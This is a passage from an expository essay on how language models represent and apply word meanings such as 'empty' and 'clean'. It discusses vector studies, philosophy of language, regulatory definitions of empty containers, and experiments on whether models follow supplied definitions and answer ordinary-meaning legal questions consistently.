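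They also copied a word's vector from one sentence to the corresponding place in the other, and concluded that the late-layer vectors do determine the model's predictions. So two vectors can look similar but have very different effects. Scott and colleagues think this explains an earlier result by Capone and others, who asked models to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings agreed moderately well with people's, but only weakly with the similarity of the models' own vectors.

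However, some of their example sentences don't suit left-to-right models. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to and including "bank", so the vector for "bank" is the same in both, and swapping one for the other would change nothing. The findings are easier to trust for pairs like the two mice, where the clue comes before the word.

### Following a vector through a sentence

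Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, measured how a chosen vector moves as a sentence gets longer. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, in which later words can change the vectors of earlier ones. They gave the model the first word, then the first two, and so on, and recorded how far the vector moved at each step.

Storer and Zimmerman tested the method on garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation that they then have to abandon. A well-known example is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Each sentence had a clearer counterpart, such as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell." A second program learned to use the movements of a vector that represents the whole text to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. It was right about 98.5% of the time on new sentences from the same collection and 99.8% on another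 collection. When Storer and Zimmerman shuffled the order of the steps and trained the program again, its accuracy fell to about 56%, not much better than guessing.

The shuffled result shows that the order of the movements matters, but not that the program detects the moment when a reader would change her mind. The clearer sentences often contain an extra "that", and if it tends to come at the same point in the sentence, shuffling would hide this clue too. Storer and Zimmerman say they have not definitively shown which feature the program uses.

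The program did almost as well with only the vector for the first word, reaching 97.8% and 99.7% on the two collections. If that word is "the", which means the same in both versions, its vector evidently carries information about the whole sentence. In a smaller exploratory study of "run", the vectors for the word seemed to group partly by sense, while the vectors for the whole text grouped more by sentence type, such as question or order.

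Other researchers want to measure separation by context without training a second program at all. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, use words that occur in different subjects with different senses, such as "current" in physics, economics and geography. All the uses start from the same stored vector, so if they separate in later layers, context must be responsible. For each use, the toolkit calculates a *silhouette score*:

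s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from that use to the others in the same subject, and b is the average distance to the uses in the other subject. A score near 1 means the two subjects are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The toolkit compares only two subjects at a time, because with three or more, the score for one pair would depend on where the others lay. It reports the score for every layer, so that users can see any separation in the middle layers, like that found by Scott and colleagues.

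The manual describes the method but reports no findings. The method's weakness is that it infers the sense of a word from the subject of the article. The vectors for "water" might separate just as well between articles on chemistry and articles on rivers, even though the word refers to the same liquid in both. A high score would show that context had changed the vectors, but a researcher would need to compare it with scores for words that have a single sense to show that the senses had separated.

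### Sorting uses into senses

Structured accounts of meaning, such as Vicente's, hold that hearers select among the parts or senses that a word already has. One might hope to find those senses in a model's vectors. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried to add them to an existing small model, SmolLM2-360M. They left the model unchanged and trained an extra component that gives each token several "sense" vectors:

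H = B + gM

B is the model's original vector at some position, M is a mixture of sense vectors from the text so far, and g is the weight given to that mixture. H is the vector the model then uses to predict the next word.

One sense vector for "article" was close to words like "published", another to "newspaper" and another to "judiciary". But Cruz and Aji use "sense" for any direction that captures some aspect of a word, and they do not claim that their senses match a dictionary's. They also used the vectors to choose among the dictionary senses of 7,253 words in context. The vectors scored 64.95 out of 100, the original model scored 56.24, and a method that always chose the dictionary's first sense scored 65.2. The best system they list that was trained on human-labelled examples scored 79.

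They also tested whether strengthening one sense vector at a time made the model more likely to produce substitutes that people had suggested, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". Their best practical method of choosing the vector made these substitutes more likely in about 90% of 5,161 cases, but the average increase was only about 0.1%.

An earlier design had the model predict words from sense vectors alone, and its predictions were much worse. One reason may be that 32 directions, a typical number of senses in such systems, covered only about 85% of the variation in the model's final vectors. The rest is not necessarily meaning, since those vectors also have to reflect grammar and what is likely to come next. Still, a contextualised vector is not a label for one of a word's senses.

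*Word sense induction* is the task of sorting the uses of a word into senses without a list of senses to start from. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that earlier tests contained too many words with several senses. They therefore used ordinary English text in which people had already marked the sense of each word. Their scores, out of 100, fall if a method puts different senses in one group or splits one sense among several:

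| Method | All words tested |
|---|---|
| Put every use of a word in a single group | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, a 2021 model designed to learn senses | 73.0 |
| Ask GPT-4o to sort the uses | 66.9 |
| Ask Llama 3.3 70B to sort the uses | 64.2 |

No method beat the single group without using a dictionary. For adjectives, the single group scored 80.0, while the best way of grouping the vectors scored 77.0. Methods that used Wiktionary, an online dictionary, did better. On a final test, the best of them scored 76.0 and the single group scored 74.4.

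The vectors may still contain information about senses. Putting all uses of a word in a single group scores well because most words in ordinary text occur mainly in one sense. A method that failed to distinguish raw carrots from raw data would lose few points if the text rarely mentioned raw data. The models that Mosolova and colleagues asked directly all date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Marques and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models matched specialised systems at identifying the sense of a word in context. Working out how many senses a word has seems to be harder, perhaps because dictionaries differ on this.

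### Grindrod's transformer theory

Grindrod asks which philosophical theory of meaning a transformer would fit if its contextualised vectors were interpretations of words. He admits this assumption is controversial. Readers who reject it can treat the transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter, as economists use simplified models of markets.

*Semantic minimalists* hold that words have standing meanings that combine by rule into a literal meaning for each sentence, even if speakers often mean something else. *Radical contextualists*, as Grindrod uses the term, hold that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. He argues that transformers fit neither view:

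1. Attention changes every token's vector, and nothing in the stored vector has to call for the change. He takes this to be modulation, and to count against theories on which context only fills slots that the words provide.
2. Stored vectors are the same kind of thing as contextualised ones. They have the same number of dimensions and seem to contain similar information about meaning. In BERT, for example, the stored vectors closest to "horse" include those for "dog", "cattle" and "cow". So the standing meaning is not the wrong kind of thing, as radical contextualists claim.
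3. But a stored vector practically never gets through the layers unchanged, and the model has no obvious fixed meaning for a whole sentence. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence before it is "London is the capital of France." This is unlike minimalism.

The model therefore always starts from a stored meaning and always alters it. Grindrod thinks this also combines two accounts of polysemy, one in which a word has a core meaning that context modifies and another in which its uses are spread over a continuous region. He notes an odd consequence for words with unrelated meanings. The closest neighbours of the stored vector for "rock" include both "stone" and "punk", as if the word had one core meaning between geology and music.

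The first step of the argument is not justified, because the vector for "the" also changes with context, although the word's meaning does not. Carston holds that the meaning of "dance" may need no adjustment in "Children in most cultures dance spontaneously", but a transformer would alter its vector there as well. The second step is not justified either, because two vectors can have the same number of dimensions and even similar neighbours without either determining what a word is true of. Travis could accept that "round" has a stored vector, just as he accepts that it has a constant meaning, and still deny that it has an extension apart from an occasion of use.

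Transformers and hearers in relevance theory both start from something stable and adjust it. But the hearer stops at the first interpretation that satisfies her, while a standard transformer puts every text through all its layers.

Grindrod also uses models to address Cappelen and Lepore's objection that people could not communicate if radical contextualism were true. He suggests that an artificial system would begin to answer the objection if it worked as radical contextualists describe and still had some of the abilities that communication requires. But he concludes that transformers do not work that way, because they keep a stored meaning for each word. They are therefore only a partial answer to the objection, showing that a system can use language fluently even though context alters every word in ways that nobody specified in advance.

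A trained transformer uses a fixed calculation to produce contextualised vectors from the stored ones and the surrounding text. Kaplan, who thought that each word needs a constant meaning that determines what it contributes in any context, might claim this as support. But the whole network performs that calculation, and nobody could work it out from the stored vector for "empty" alone.

### From a vector to an extension

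The evidence so far gives two reasons not to equate a change in a word's vector with a change in its extension. First, an irrelevant remark before "The bottle is empty" can change the vector for "empty" without changing the word's extension. Second, what counts as compliance differs between the two instructions about recycling and medicine, although a left-to-right model's vector for "empty" is the same in both.

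Getting a word's extension from its vector requires a rule that takes the vector and a particular container and returns yes or no. In the invented example, the vector for "empty" after "drum" is (1.33, 3.34). That might indicate that the emptiness concerns liquids and gases, but it doesn't determine whether a drum with 3 ml of petrol is empty. To answer that, someone would have to find out how the rest of the model uses the vector.

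Researchers could train a second program to predict a tolerance in millilitres from the vectors. But as Marques and colleagues point out, such a program's success shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it.

A model can probably tell two senses of a word apart more easily than it can set a threshold within one sense. "Raw data" and "raw chicken" tend to occur near different words, and a system that learns from text can use those words to separate the two senses. But "empty" has the same sense for a recycling bottle and a medicine bottle, and people rarely write down how many drops may stay in either. A model that separated every sense of "empty" perfectly might therefore still misjudge whether a bottle is empty enough for its purpose. None of the vector studies described above tests for such a threshold.

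It makes more sense to look for thresholds in what a model does. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) describes a method for words like "slightly" and "substantially". The model is asked to increase a task's resources "slightly" and must reply with a command containing a number. A separate program with fixed rules then evaluates the result. A researcher could test "empty" similarly, by telling a model how much liquid remains in a bottle and recording the amount at which it stops ordering another rinse. That would measure a threshold for one model and one wording of the instruction. If the threshold changed when the bottle was meant for medicine, the model would be adjusting to the bottle's intended use, whether or not its vector for "empty" had changed.

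### Whether a model means anything by "empty"

Some philosophers would call this comparison between models and speakers misguided. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meanings on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Their first examples are of ambiguous words. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she has in mind determines whether she has mentioned an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if everyone around her assumes the other. They think words with a variable standard, such as "tall", work the same way. Suppose Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is quite tall. Her statement is true because she means tall for a boy of his age. If a model produced the same sentence unprompted, nothing would determine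 the comparison, so the sentence would not express a definite claim.

The intentions need not be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal leads Sita to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even unconscious intentions, because models learn only to predict tokens, many of which are fragments of words, and the same design can process proteins or brain scans. They add that "bat" has the same vector whichever thing it refers to. That is true of the stored vector but not generally of the contextualised one, which can differ if an earlier word gives a clue. They could reply that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, so a difference between two vectors does not amount to an intention to talk about animals. This is a better argument, and it is consistent with the point that vectors do not determine extensions.

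The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend models by pointing out that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. A girl who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still talk about him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Models get their words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word also takes an intention. In any case, borrowing could at best give a model the standing meaning of "tall", and would not determine whether Malik should be compared with other five-year-olds.

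Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is less of a threat if Travis is right that the occasion sets the standard for applying a word. On his view, Jones can say truly or falsely that the oven is hot without thinking of any temperature. If a model answers someone who is about to bake a pizza, her purpose could set the standard for "hot" in its answer, although Travis was writing about people and may not have wanted to extend his view to machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow a similar small exception, saying that the meaning of "tall" in a model's output is indeterminate unless the output is "piggy-backing" on what a user has written.

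Their argument casts much less doubt on the meaning of the user's own words. When a supervisor tells an assistant to empty a bottle, she has the intentions they require, so her instruction has a meaning and a compliance condition. They deny that a model interprets the instruction as a person would, because it has no beliefs about what the words refer to. But whether the bottle ends up empty enough depends on what the assistant does to it, and a machine can meet her condition without meaning anything, just as a dishwasher can clean plates.

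The argument matters more when the assistant reports back, for example by writing "The drum is empty" to a fire officer. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the sentence has only *ersatz* meaning, which the officer gives it by reading it as if a competent speaker had written it. They accept that people can often learn from such sentences. But if the officer takes "empty" to exclude vapour and the assistant has checked only for liquid, she cannot appeal to what the assistant meant. She would do better to ask for the vapour reading.

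## Whether a definition can fix a word's extension

A fire officer who doesn't want to rely on the ordinary meaning of "empty" can define the word. She could tell her assistant that a drum is empty only if a gas meter detects no petrol vapour inside. If such definitions work, they fix a word's extension, and an AI can apply it regardless of the word's ordinary meaning. Regulators have written such definitions for decades, and have often had to answer questions about what the definitions meant.

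### When a drum is legally empty

In the United States, anyone who handles hazardous waste has to follow rules on how to store, move and report it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Residues of hazardous waste in empty containers* exempts any waste that remains in an empty container from most of these rules, so it has to define "empty". For most kinds of waste, a container is empty if it meets both of these conditions:

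1. Someone has removed all the waste that the methods commonly employed for that type of container can remove. Pouring, pumping and aspirating are the regulation's examples.
2. Either no more than 2.5 centimetres (one inch) of residue remains on the bottom, or the residue weighs no more than 3% of the container's total capacity. For containers larger than 119 US gallons, or about 450 litres, the weight limit is 0.3%.

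A 55-gallon drum holds about 208 litres, so 3% of its capacity is about six litres. A drum with six litres of tar stuck to the bottom can therefore count as empty, while a drum with one litre of thin solvent does not, because someone could have poured the solvent out. This is very different from the strict meaning of "empty" that Kennedy and McNally propose. It isn't a lower threshold on the same scale either, since the drum that counts as empty contains more than the one that doesn't.

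Compressed gases and acute hazardous wastes are especially dangerous and have their own definitions of "empty". A container of compressed gas is empty when its pressure "approaches atmospheric", although a propane cylinder at that pressure is still full of propane. A container of acute hazardous waste is usually made empty by rinsing it three times with a solvent that can remove the chemical, and the regulation sets no limit on how much may remain afterwards.

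These definitions make many verdicts checkable. Two inspectors with a ruler and a scale should usually agree on whether a drum meets the definition, without knowing what its owner plans to do with it. The people who drafted the regulation had already considered the word's purpose, which was to mark when leftover waste no longer needs full regulation.

### What the definition left open

The regulation joins its tests in the form "A, and B, or C", where A is removing what the usual methods can remove, B is the one-inch limit and C is the weight limit. This can mean two things:

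- A and (B or C)
- (A and B) or C

On the second reading, a drum with 3% of its contents left would be empty even if nobody had tried to pour out the rest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the first reading, which matches the numbered conditions above.

In 1984 an official in one of the agency's regional offices asked about railway tank cars. Skinner (1984), in *Empty Container Rule*, replied that if a car has a bottom valve and opening it would remove more waste, the agency expects people to use the valve. Likewise, they have to turn a drum upside down if that removes more than a hand pump does. He explained that "commonly employed" refers to the industry's normal practice, not to what one particular person does.

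So two tank cars can hold the same residue even if only one counts as empty, because nobody opened a valve on the other. The extension of "empty" can also change while the text stays the same. If a better pump became standard in the industry, a drum drained with the old pump might no longer count as empty.

States can add their own readings. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency requires that a container of material that is normally poured out not drip when turned upside down. It accepts an inch of residue only if the residue is tar or something similarly thick. The federal figures have also changed. The boundary between the two weight limits was once 110 gallons, so a 115-gallon container with 2% left in it would have failed the weight test then but would pass now.

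### The same drum under other rules

Suppose someone has drained a drum of waste petrol as far as the usual methods allow, but it still contains vapour, like the drums Whorf described. The drum is empty under the waste definition.

In the transport rules of the Code of Federal Regulations, a drum that contains only residue is an "empty packaging", but carriers must generally handle it as they did when it held more. They can ignore the rules only if the drum meets further conditions, and one way to meet them is to clean out the residue and purge the vapour until no potential hazard remains.

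In 2024 a company asked the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) about drums it had emptied as far as practicable but had not cleaned, refilled or purged. PHMSA replied in *Interpretation Response #24-0053* (2024) that the drums did not qualify as empty packagings. The regulation uses "empty packaging" for drums with residue, so PHMSA must be using the phrase more narrowly in the letter, to mean only packagings that qualify for the exemption.

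Welders have to meet a stricter standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Welding, Cutting and Brazing* forbids work on a used drum until cleaning has made it "absolutely certain" that the drum contains nothing flammable, and no grease, tar or other substance that could give off flammable or toxic vapour when hot.

| Purpose | Result for the drained petrol drum |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the hazardous-waste rules still cover the residue | The drum is empty, so they mostly don't. |
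| Deciding whether the drum can travel as if it were harmless | It doesn't qualify, because it contains vapour. |
| Deciding whether someone can weld it | Nobody may weld it until it is clean enough. |

A worker who learnt the waste definition of "empty" and then welded every drum that met it could cause the kind of fire Whorf investigated. He would be using a correct definition for a purpose its drafters did not have in mind. An assistant that looked up "empty" in a database of legal definitions could make the same mistake.

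### Clean air and clean plates

Definitions of "clean" have the same strengths and weaknesses. Manufacturers of microchips and medicines work in cleanrooms, where filters keep down the number of particles in the air. ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015) grades the air in these rooms by how many particles of a given size a cubic metre contains. For example, the limit for particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger is 3,520 in class 5 and 3,520,000 in class 8. A machine counts the particles by the light they scatter, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the air is clean.

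The classes cover only minimum particle sizes from 0.1 to 5 micrometres. The standard also cannot be used to determine what the particles are made of or whether they are radioactive or alive. Harmless dust and bacteria are counted the same way, and a poisonous gas does not affect the count. A surgeon who asks for clean air would also need another test.

Some definitions are entirely formal. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2021, tests household robots in simulated homes. Its designers wrote the goal of each activity in a logical language, which originally had no term for "clean". It had "dusty" and "stained" instead, and the goal of a cleaning activity required that certain objects no longer be one or the other. For washing plates, the condition could be:

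for every plate p, not stained(p)

The simulator represents dirt as small particles on an object's surface. A plate no longer counts as stained once the robot has removed a large enough share of them. In a later version, BEHAVIOR-1K, goals instead name a substance that must not cover the object, which helps specify what the object must be clean of.

A program can always determine whether a plate in the simulation meets this condition. But the condition doesn't cover germs, and a plate can pass with some particles still on it. A robot could therefore meet the condition and still leave a plate that would embarrass a host or make a guest ill.

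### Whether a more exact definition would help

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that drafters could never complete a definition by adding a clause for each new problem. In his best-known example, chemists have defined gold precisely enough for every sample they have met, but they could still find a substance that passes all their tests and gives off a new kind of radiation. They could not tell from the definition whether to call it gold, because nobody had considered such a case.

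Waismann used the term *open texture* for the possibility of doubtful cases that nobody has foreseen, and he distinguished it from vagueness. A limit in millilitres can remove the vagueness of "empty", but open texture remains however exact the rule is.

The waste definition has open texture too. Suppose the wall of a new kind of plastic drum soaks up a litre of waste, and no common method can remove it. The weight limit applies to what remains "in the container", and the drafters may not have considered whether waste inside the wall counts. They could add a clause about absorbent walls, but someone might then invent a drum whose wall turns the waste into a different poison.

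Tank cars with bottom valves, on the other hand, were familiar. The official who asked about them was unsure because the words in a definition can themselves be narrowed or broadened. PHMSA's 2024 letter has a clearer example. The transport rules do not apply to a packaging that is "unused", and the company asked what that meant. The regulator quoted a standard dictionary, which defines the word as "has never been used before". It then explained that, in this context, a packaging is unused only if nobody has filled it, offered it for transport or done anything equivalent.

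A drum that someone has used as a seat is no longer unused under the dictionary's definition, but it presumably still is unused under the regulator's explanation, since sitting on a drum leaves no chemicals inside. So the regulator had to narrow the dictionary's definition to suit the rule's purpose, much as relevance theorists say that hearers narrow ordinary words. Someone must still decide which actions are "equivalent" under the explanation.

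Regulators sometimes leave a word undefined on purpose. In 2002 a traveller asked whether he could pack a camping stove and fuel bottles in his checked baggage after draining and air-drying them. Gale (2002), in *Interpretation Response #02-0033*, explained that the methods for cleaning and purging a packaging were "intentionally not defined" because they vary so much with its material and type. The bottles were exempt if they held no residue or vapour that met the legal definition of a hazard. This rule is harder to check than a limit in centimetres, but it is less likely to give the wrong result because it is based on the outcome the regulator wants.

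### Whether numbers and logic end the regress

Searle thought that every clause added to an order would rest on its own background assumptions. Numbers seem the most likely exception, since nobody broadens "2.5" to include 4, but how to apply them remains uncertain. Sludge rarely lies flat, so an inspector has to decide whether to measure its average depth or its deepest point. The regulation also equates 2.5 centimetres with one inch, but an inch is 2.54 centimetres, so residue 2.52 centimetres deep exceeds the metric limit but not the limit in inches.

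That fifth of a millimetre probably does not matter. Measurable terms usually reduce the regress to doubts that are unimportant or that inspectors can settle by agreeing on a method, though they do not end it. Travis could still insist that the occasion determines what counts as meeting the definition, just as it determines which ovens count as "shmot". The tank cars support him, because whether they were empty depended on what equipment was there and what the industry normally did. But a drum containing 20 litres of pourable solvent is not empty on any reading that a regulator would consider.

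A formal definition can end the regress, but only within a formal system. The simulator in BEHAVIOR contains only the kinds of object and dirt that its programmers put there, so a plate cannot turn out to have a property they didn't foresee, as Waismann's gold could for a chemist. Someone who used the same condition to judge a real robot's washing-up would have to decide whether a scratch, a watermark or a faded pattern counted as a stain, which the condition's logical form does not settle.

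Regulators also depend on people being able to ask them questions. Their written replies can't show how often a definition leaves someone in doubt, since people write only when they are unsure, but each reply settles similar cases for later readers. An assistant that has the text of a definition, but no such replies and nobody to ask, has less guidance than an inspector.

### Whether a model keeps to a definition it is given

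A definition also helps only if the assistant follows it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this by giving familiar words new meanings. They used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 30 common words such as "dog", "bank" and "cold", which form 870 ordered pairs. They explain the method with "mouse" and "letter":

1. They tell the model to interpret the word "letter" as if it were "mouse".
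2. In some tests, they add a sentence that uses one of the two words, either normally or where the other word would belong. They don't say what it has to do with the definition.
3. They give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and record how likely it is to continue with each of the two words.

With no definition, the average probability was 0% for the word the definition favored (such as "letter") and 18% for the natural word (such as "mouse"). With the definition and no added sentence, these averages were 59% and 2%. So the model used the definition, though far from every time.

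They then added a sentence, and the result depended on how that sentence related to the definition. The table keeps the same definition throughout, and the sentences about stamps are made-up examples of the same kind as theirs.

| Relation to the definition | Added sentence | What it suggests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | The letter eats crumbs. | "Letter" means mouse. | Almost none. "Letter" remains the likelier word. |
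| Contradicting | She put a stamp on the mouse. | "Mouse" means letter. | A reversal. "Mouse" becomes likelier than "letter". |
| Competing | The mouse eats crumbs. | "Mouse" still means mouse. | Also a reversal. |
| Compatible | She put a stamp on the letter. | "Letter" still means letter. | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" does not overtake it. |

The same sentences had almost no effect when the model had received no definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treated the definition as evidence open to revision by later text, not as a fixed rule. They cautiously compare this with relevance theory.

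It is less clear that the model misunderstood anything. The definition covers how to read "letter", but the test measures which word the model writes. A person who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" could still call a mouse a mouse, so in the competing case the model may have returned to the ordinary word without abandoning the definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this gap. They repeated the experiment on 56 pairs with four other wordings, one of which told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. The pattern was much the same, which suggests that the model did not separate interpreting the words from producing them.

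Repetition is another possible explanation, since models tend to reuse words that have just appeared. The added sentence contained the word that ended up more likely, which was "mouse" in both reversals and "letter" in the reinforcing case. But repetition does not explain why "letter" became less likely in the compatible case, where the added sentence also contained it. Goworek and Dubossarsky say that only a study of the model's internal workings could distinguish between these explanations. Their results come from a single model and a small set of words that recur across the pairs, so other models may behave differently.

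### Telling a model to ignore a definition

Models sometimes use a definition when they shouldn't. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences into English. Each prompt gave a common noun a new meaning, such as "apple" for the word that normally means "programmer". The researchers used 150 nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. They put each noun in one sentence that suited its usual meaning and another that suited the new meaning, such as a sentence about ripeness. They introduced the definition in five ways.

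| What the prompt said about the definition | Translations that used the new meaning |
|---|---|
| Ignore any newly created rule about words | 59.70% |
| It is part of a language game | 71.72% |
| It belongs to a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.52% |
| Nothing, except that it came from a lexicon | 81.96% |
| Use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.46% |

Overall, the models used the new meaning in 75.07% of translations. Seven of the nine used it more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore the new meaning. The models still used it in 64.29% of cases when the sentence suited the usual meaning, so they were not just trying to make sense of odd sentences. In a second experiment, where both meanings came from the same category and fitted the sentence equally well, they used the new meaning in 79.58% of cases.

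Part of this may be a reasonable response to a strange prompt. People seldom state a definition right after telling someone to ignore it, and a hearer who expects every remark to be relevant might wonder why they had bothered. But a model can follow the instruction. When Wu and colleagues turned on GPT-5.5's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, its use of the definition under the "ignore" prompt fell from 29.08% to 0%. Under the other four prompts it used the definition more than 99% of the time. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen models, which then almost always used the new meaning, even when told not to. An employer therefore can't assume that reasoning will make a model better at setting a definition aside.

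The models used the new meaning less often when the prompt stated the definition less firmly. Changing "means" to "may mean" in every prompt reduced use of the new meaning from 75.07% to 57.34%. The drop was about 25 percentage points in sentences that suited the usual meaning, but only about 11 in sentences that suited the new one. This is sensible, since "may mean" leaves open whether the new meaning applies in a given sentence.

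Repeating the definition did not reliably make models follow it. Five copies in a row, placed between the task instructions and the Mandarin sentence, slightly lowered use of the new meaning, to 71.65%. One copy before the instructions and another after the sentence raised it to 86.56%. When the prompt told the models to ignore the definition, these two copies still raised use of the new meaning, to 77.83%. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out a definition known to be unsuitable instead of including it and asking the model to disregard it. The same advice would apply to an employer who pastes the waste regulation into the instructions for a welding job.

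These percentages come from one language pair, five kinds of noun and one sentence pattern for each kind, so they may not carry over to other instructions. More importantly, both experiments replace one familiar meaning with another, which a model can handle by swapping "mouse" for "letter" or "programmer" for "apple", without judging which things a word covers. Swapping words is not enough to apply the waste regulation, because the model has to recognise that a drum holding six litres of tar can count as empty while one holding a litre of solvent does not, even though the second looks emptier. A closer test would give models the regulation, describe drums just above and just below its limits, and ask which are empty.

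## Which sense models choose when an instruction leaves it open

Few people who write "clean" or "finished" in an instruction say how strictly they mean it. A model acting on the word still applies some standard, and researchers can often infer that standard from its behavior.

### Words for chance, and requirements nobody wrote down

Words for probability are easy to test because researchers have been asking people for decades what percentages they attach to them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that several language models gave for such words with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people do and gave similar numbers at the extremes, but their numbers tended to be higher. The numbers for "possible" varied most across the models, and people don't agree on one either.

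A model can rank words such as "unlikely" and "likely" correctly and still misread an instruction that uses them. Suppose an engineer writes, "Skip the second inspection if a leak is unlikely." A model that takes "unlikely" to cover higher chances than she does will skip inspections she wanted. People have this problem with each other too. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* cites research on "many" and "most" in which people tended to agree on how such words rank but not on the quantities they stand for.

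Most instructions leave out whole requirements as well as numbers. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, built an automatic check for each, and tested models on prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others. The models often met the omitted requirements, but inconsistently, and after an update a model was more likely to start failing an omitted requirement than a stated one. Putting all the requirements into one prompt made the models perform worse, because they have trouble following long, complex instructions.

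An accountant who tells a model to "clean up" a spreadsheet and likes the result has learnt only how that version of that model handles "clean up". Given the same instruction, the next version may delete rows she wanted to keep.

Models can be good at working out what someone left unsaid. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a contract provision in each of three disputes and asked people and six models what it must have meant. The researchers ran each model 20 times without tools. Across the three disputes, the models found the correct meaning about twice as often as people. People with more legal training did better than those with less. Three disputes are too few for a general conclusion. Contracts also follow familiar patterns, so the models may have relied on what such contracts usually contain, which would help less with an employer whose habits are unusual.

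### Asking a model what "landscaping" covers

American judges often interpret a law or contract by its *ordinary meaning*, which is how ordinary speakers would understand it. Some have asked a chatbot what a word covers. In a 2024 case, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, reasoning that models learn from so much everyday text that they may be able to predict how people ordinarily use words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that he assumed there was one correct answer and that a capable model could reliably supply it.

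When Lee and Egbert later put his trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times, it answered with a plain yes 68 times. In 18 answers it said the work could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and in 14 it attached conditions. A judge who asked only once would probably have received a plain yes.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer more than repeating it does. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. More than 1,300 English speakers had already judged these scenarios. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and a driver claims for a satellite navigation system damaged in an accident. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, using nine wordings that should all lead to the same verdict. For example, they changed "yes or no"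 to "no or yes", and asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered or agreed that he was not.

The model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Changing the statement that two Llama models had to agree with from "covered" to "not covered" moved the share of verdicts in favour of the policyholder by about 45 percentage points. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plainest question, so their answers did not depend on what "accessory" or "landscaping" covers.

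Requiring the same verdict for all nine wordings makes the best model look less consistent than it was. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the wordings are also hard for people, such as asking whether someone disagrees that John is not covered, and a model that gets this wrong may have trouble with negation rather than with "landscaping". But even without the four wordings that most often produced a different verdict from the rest, models gave the same verdict for all five remaining wordings only a third of the time.

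Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's, and GPT-4 came closest. With a cut-off chosen in hindsight to suit the human answers, it matched the majority on 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have matched on 61%. It disagreed sharply with people about a sculptor who filled her bath with paint. The bath cracked, the paint damaged her walls, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people's judgments were that she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her. The question included an instruction to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bath surely is one, but most people may have been thinking that paint is not water.

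Most of these models were small, and none is recent. Researchers disagree about how much of this instability comes from the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that part of it comes from rigid scoring, because differences between prompts shrank substantially when another model graded the answers. Rigid scoring explains less of the instability here, since Purushothama and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with verdicts they had extracted by hand and found the automatic method more robust. Differences in wording don't explain all of the instability either. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 questions drawn from real cases. Even when set to be as predictable as possible, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the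 same question again.

### When models agree and people do not

Studies from 2026 raise almost the opposite worry, that models' answers vary too little. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were generally within the range of people's but varied much less. If people's idea of a reasonable delay runs from two days to three weeks, a model that always says one week is close to the middle, but its answer doesn't show how much people differ.

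*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Examiners and models agreed where the marking rules settled the grade. The rules did not cover one point, and the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings. Of the 26 models, 22 followed the majority's reading or came close to it. That majority was only two people, so the study cannot show which reading most examiners hold. It does show that a lawyer who got the same answer from several models could easily mistake an open question for a settled one.

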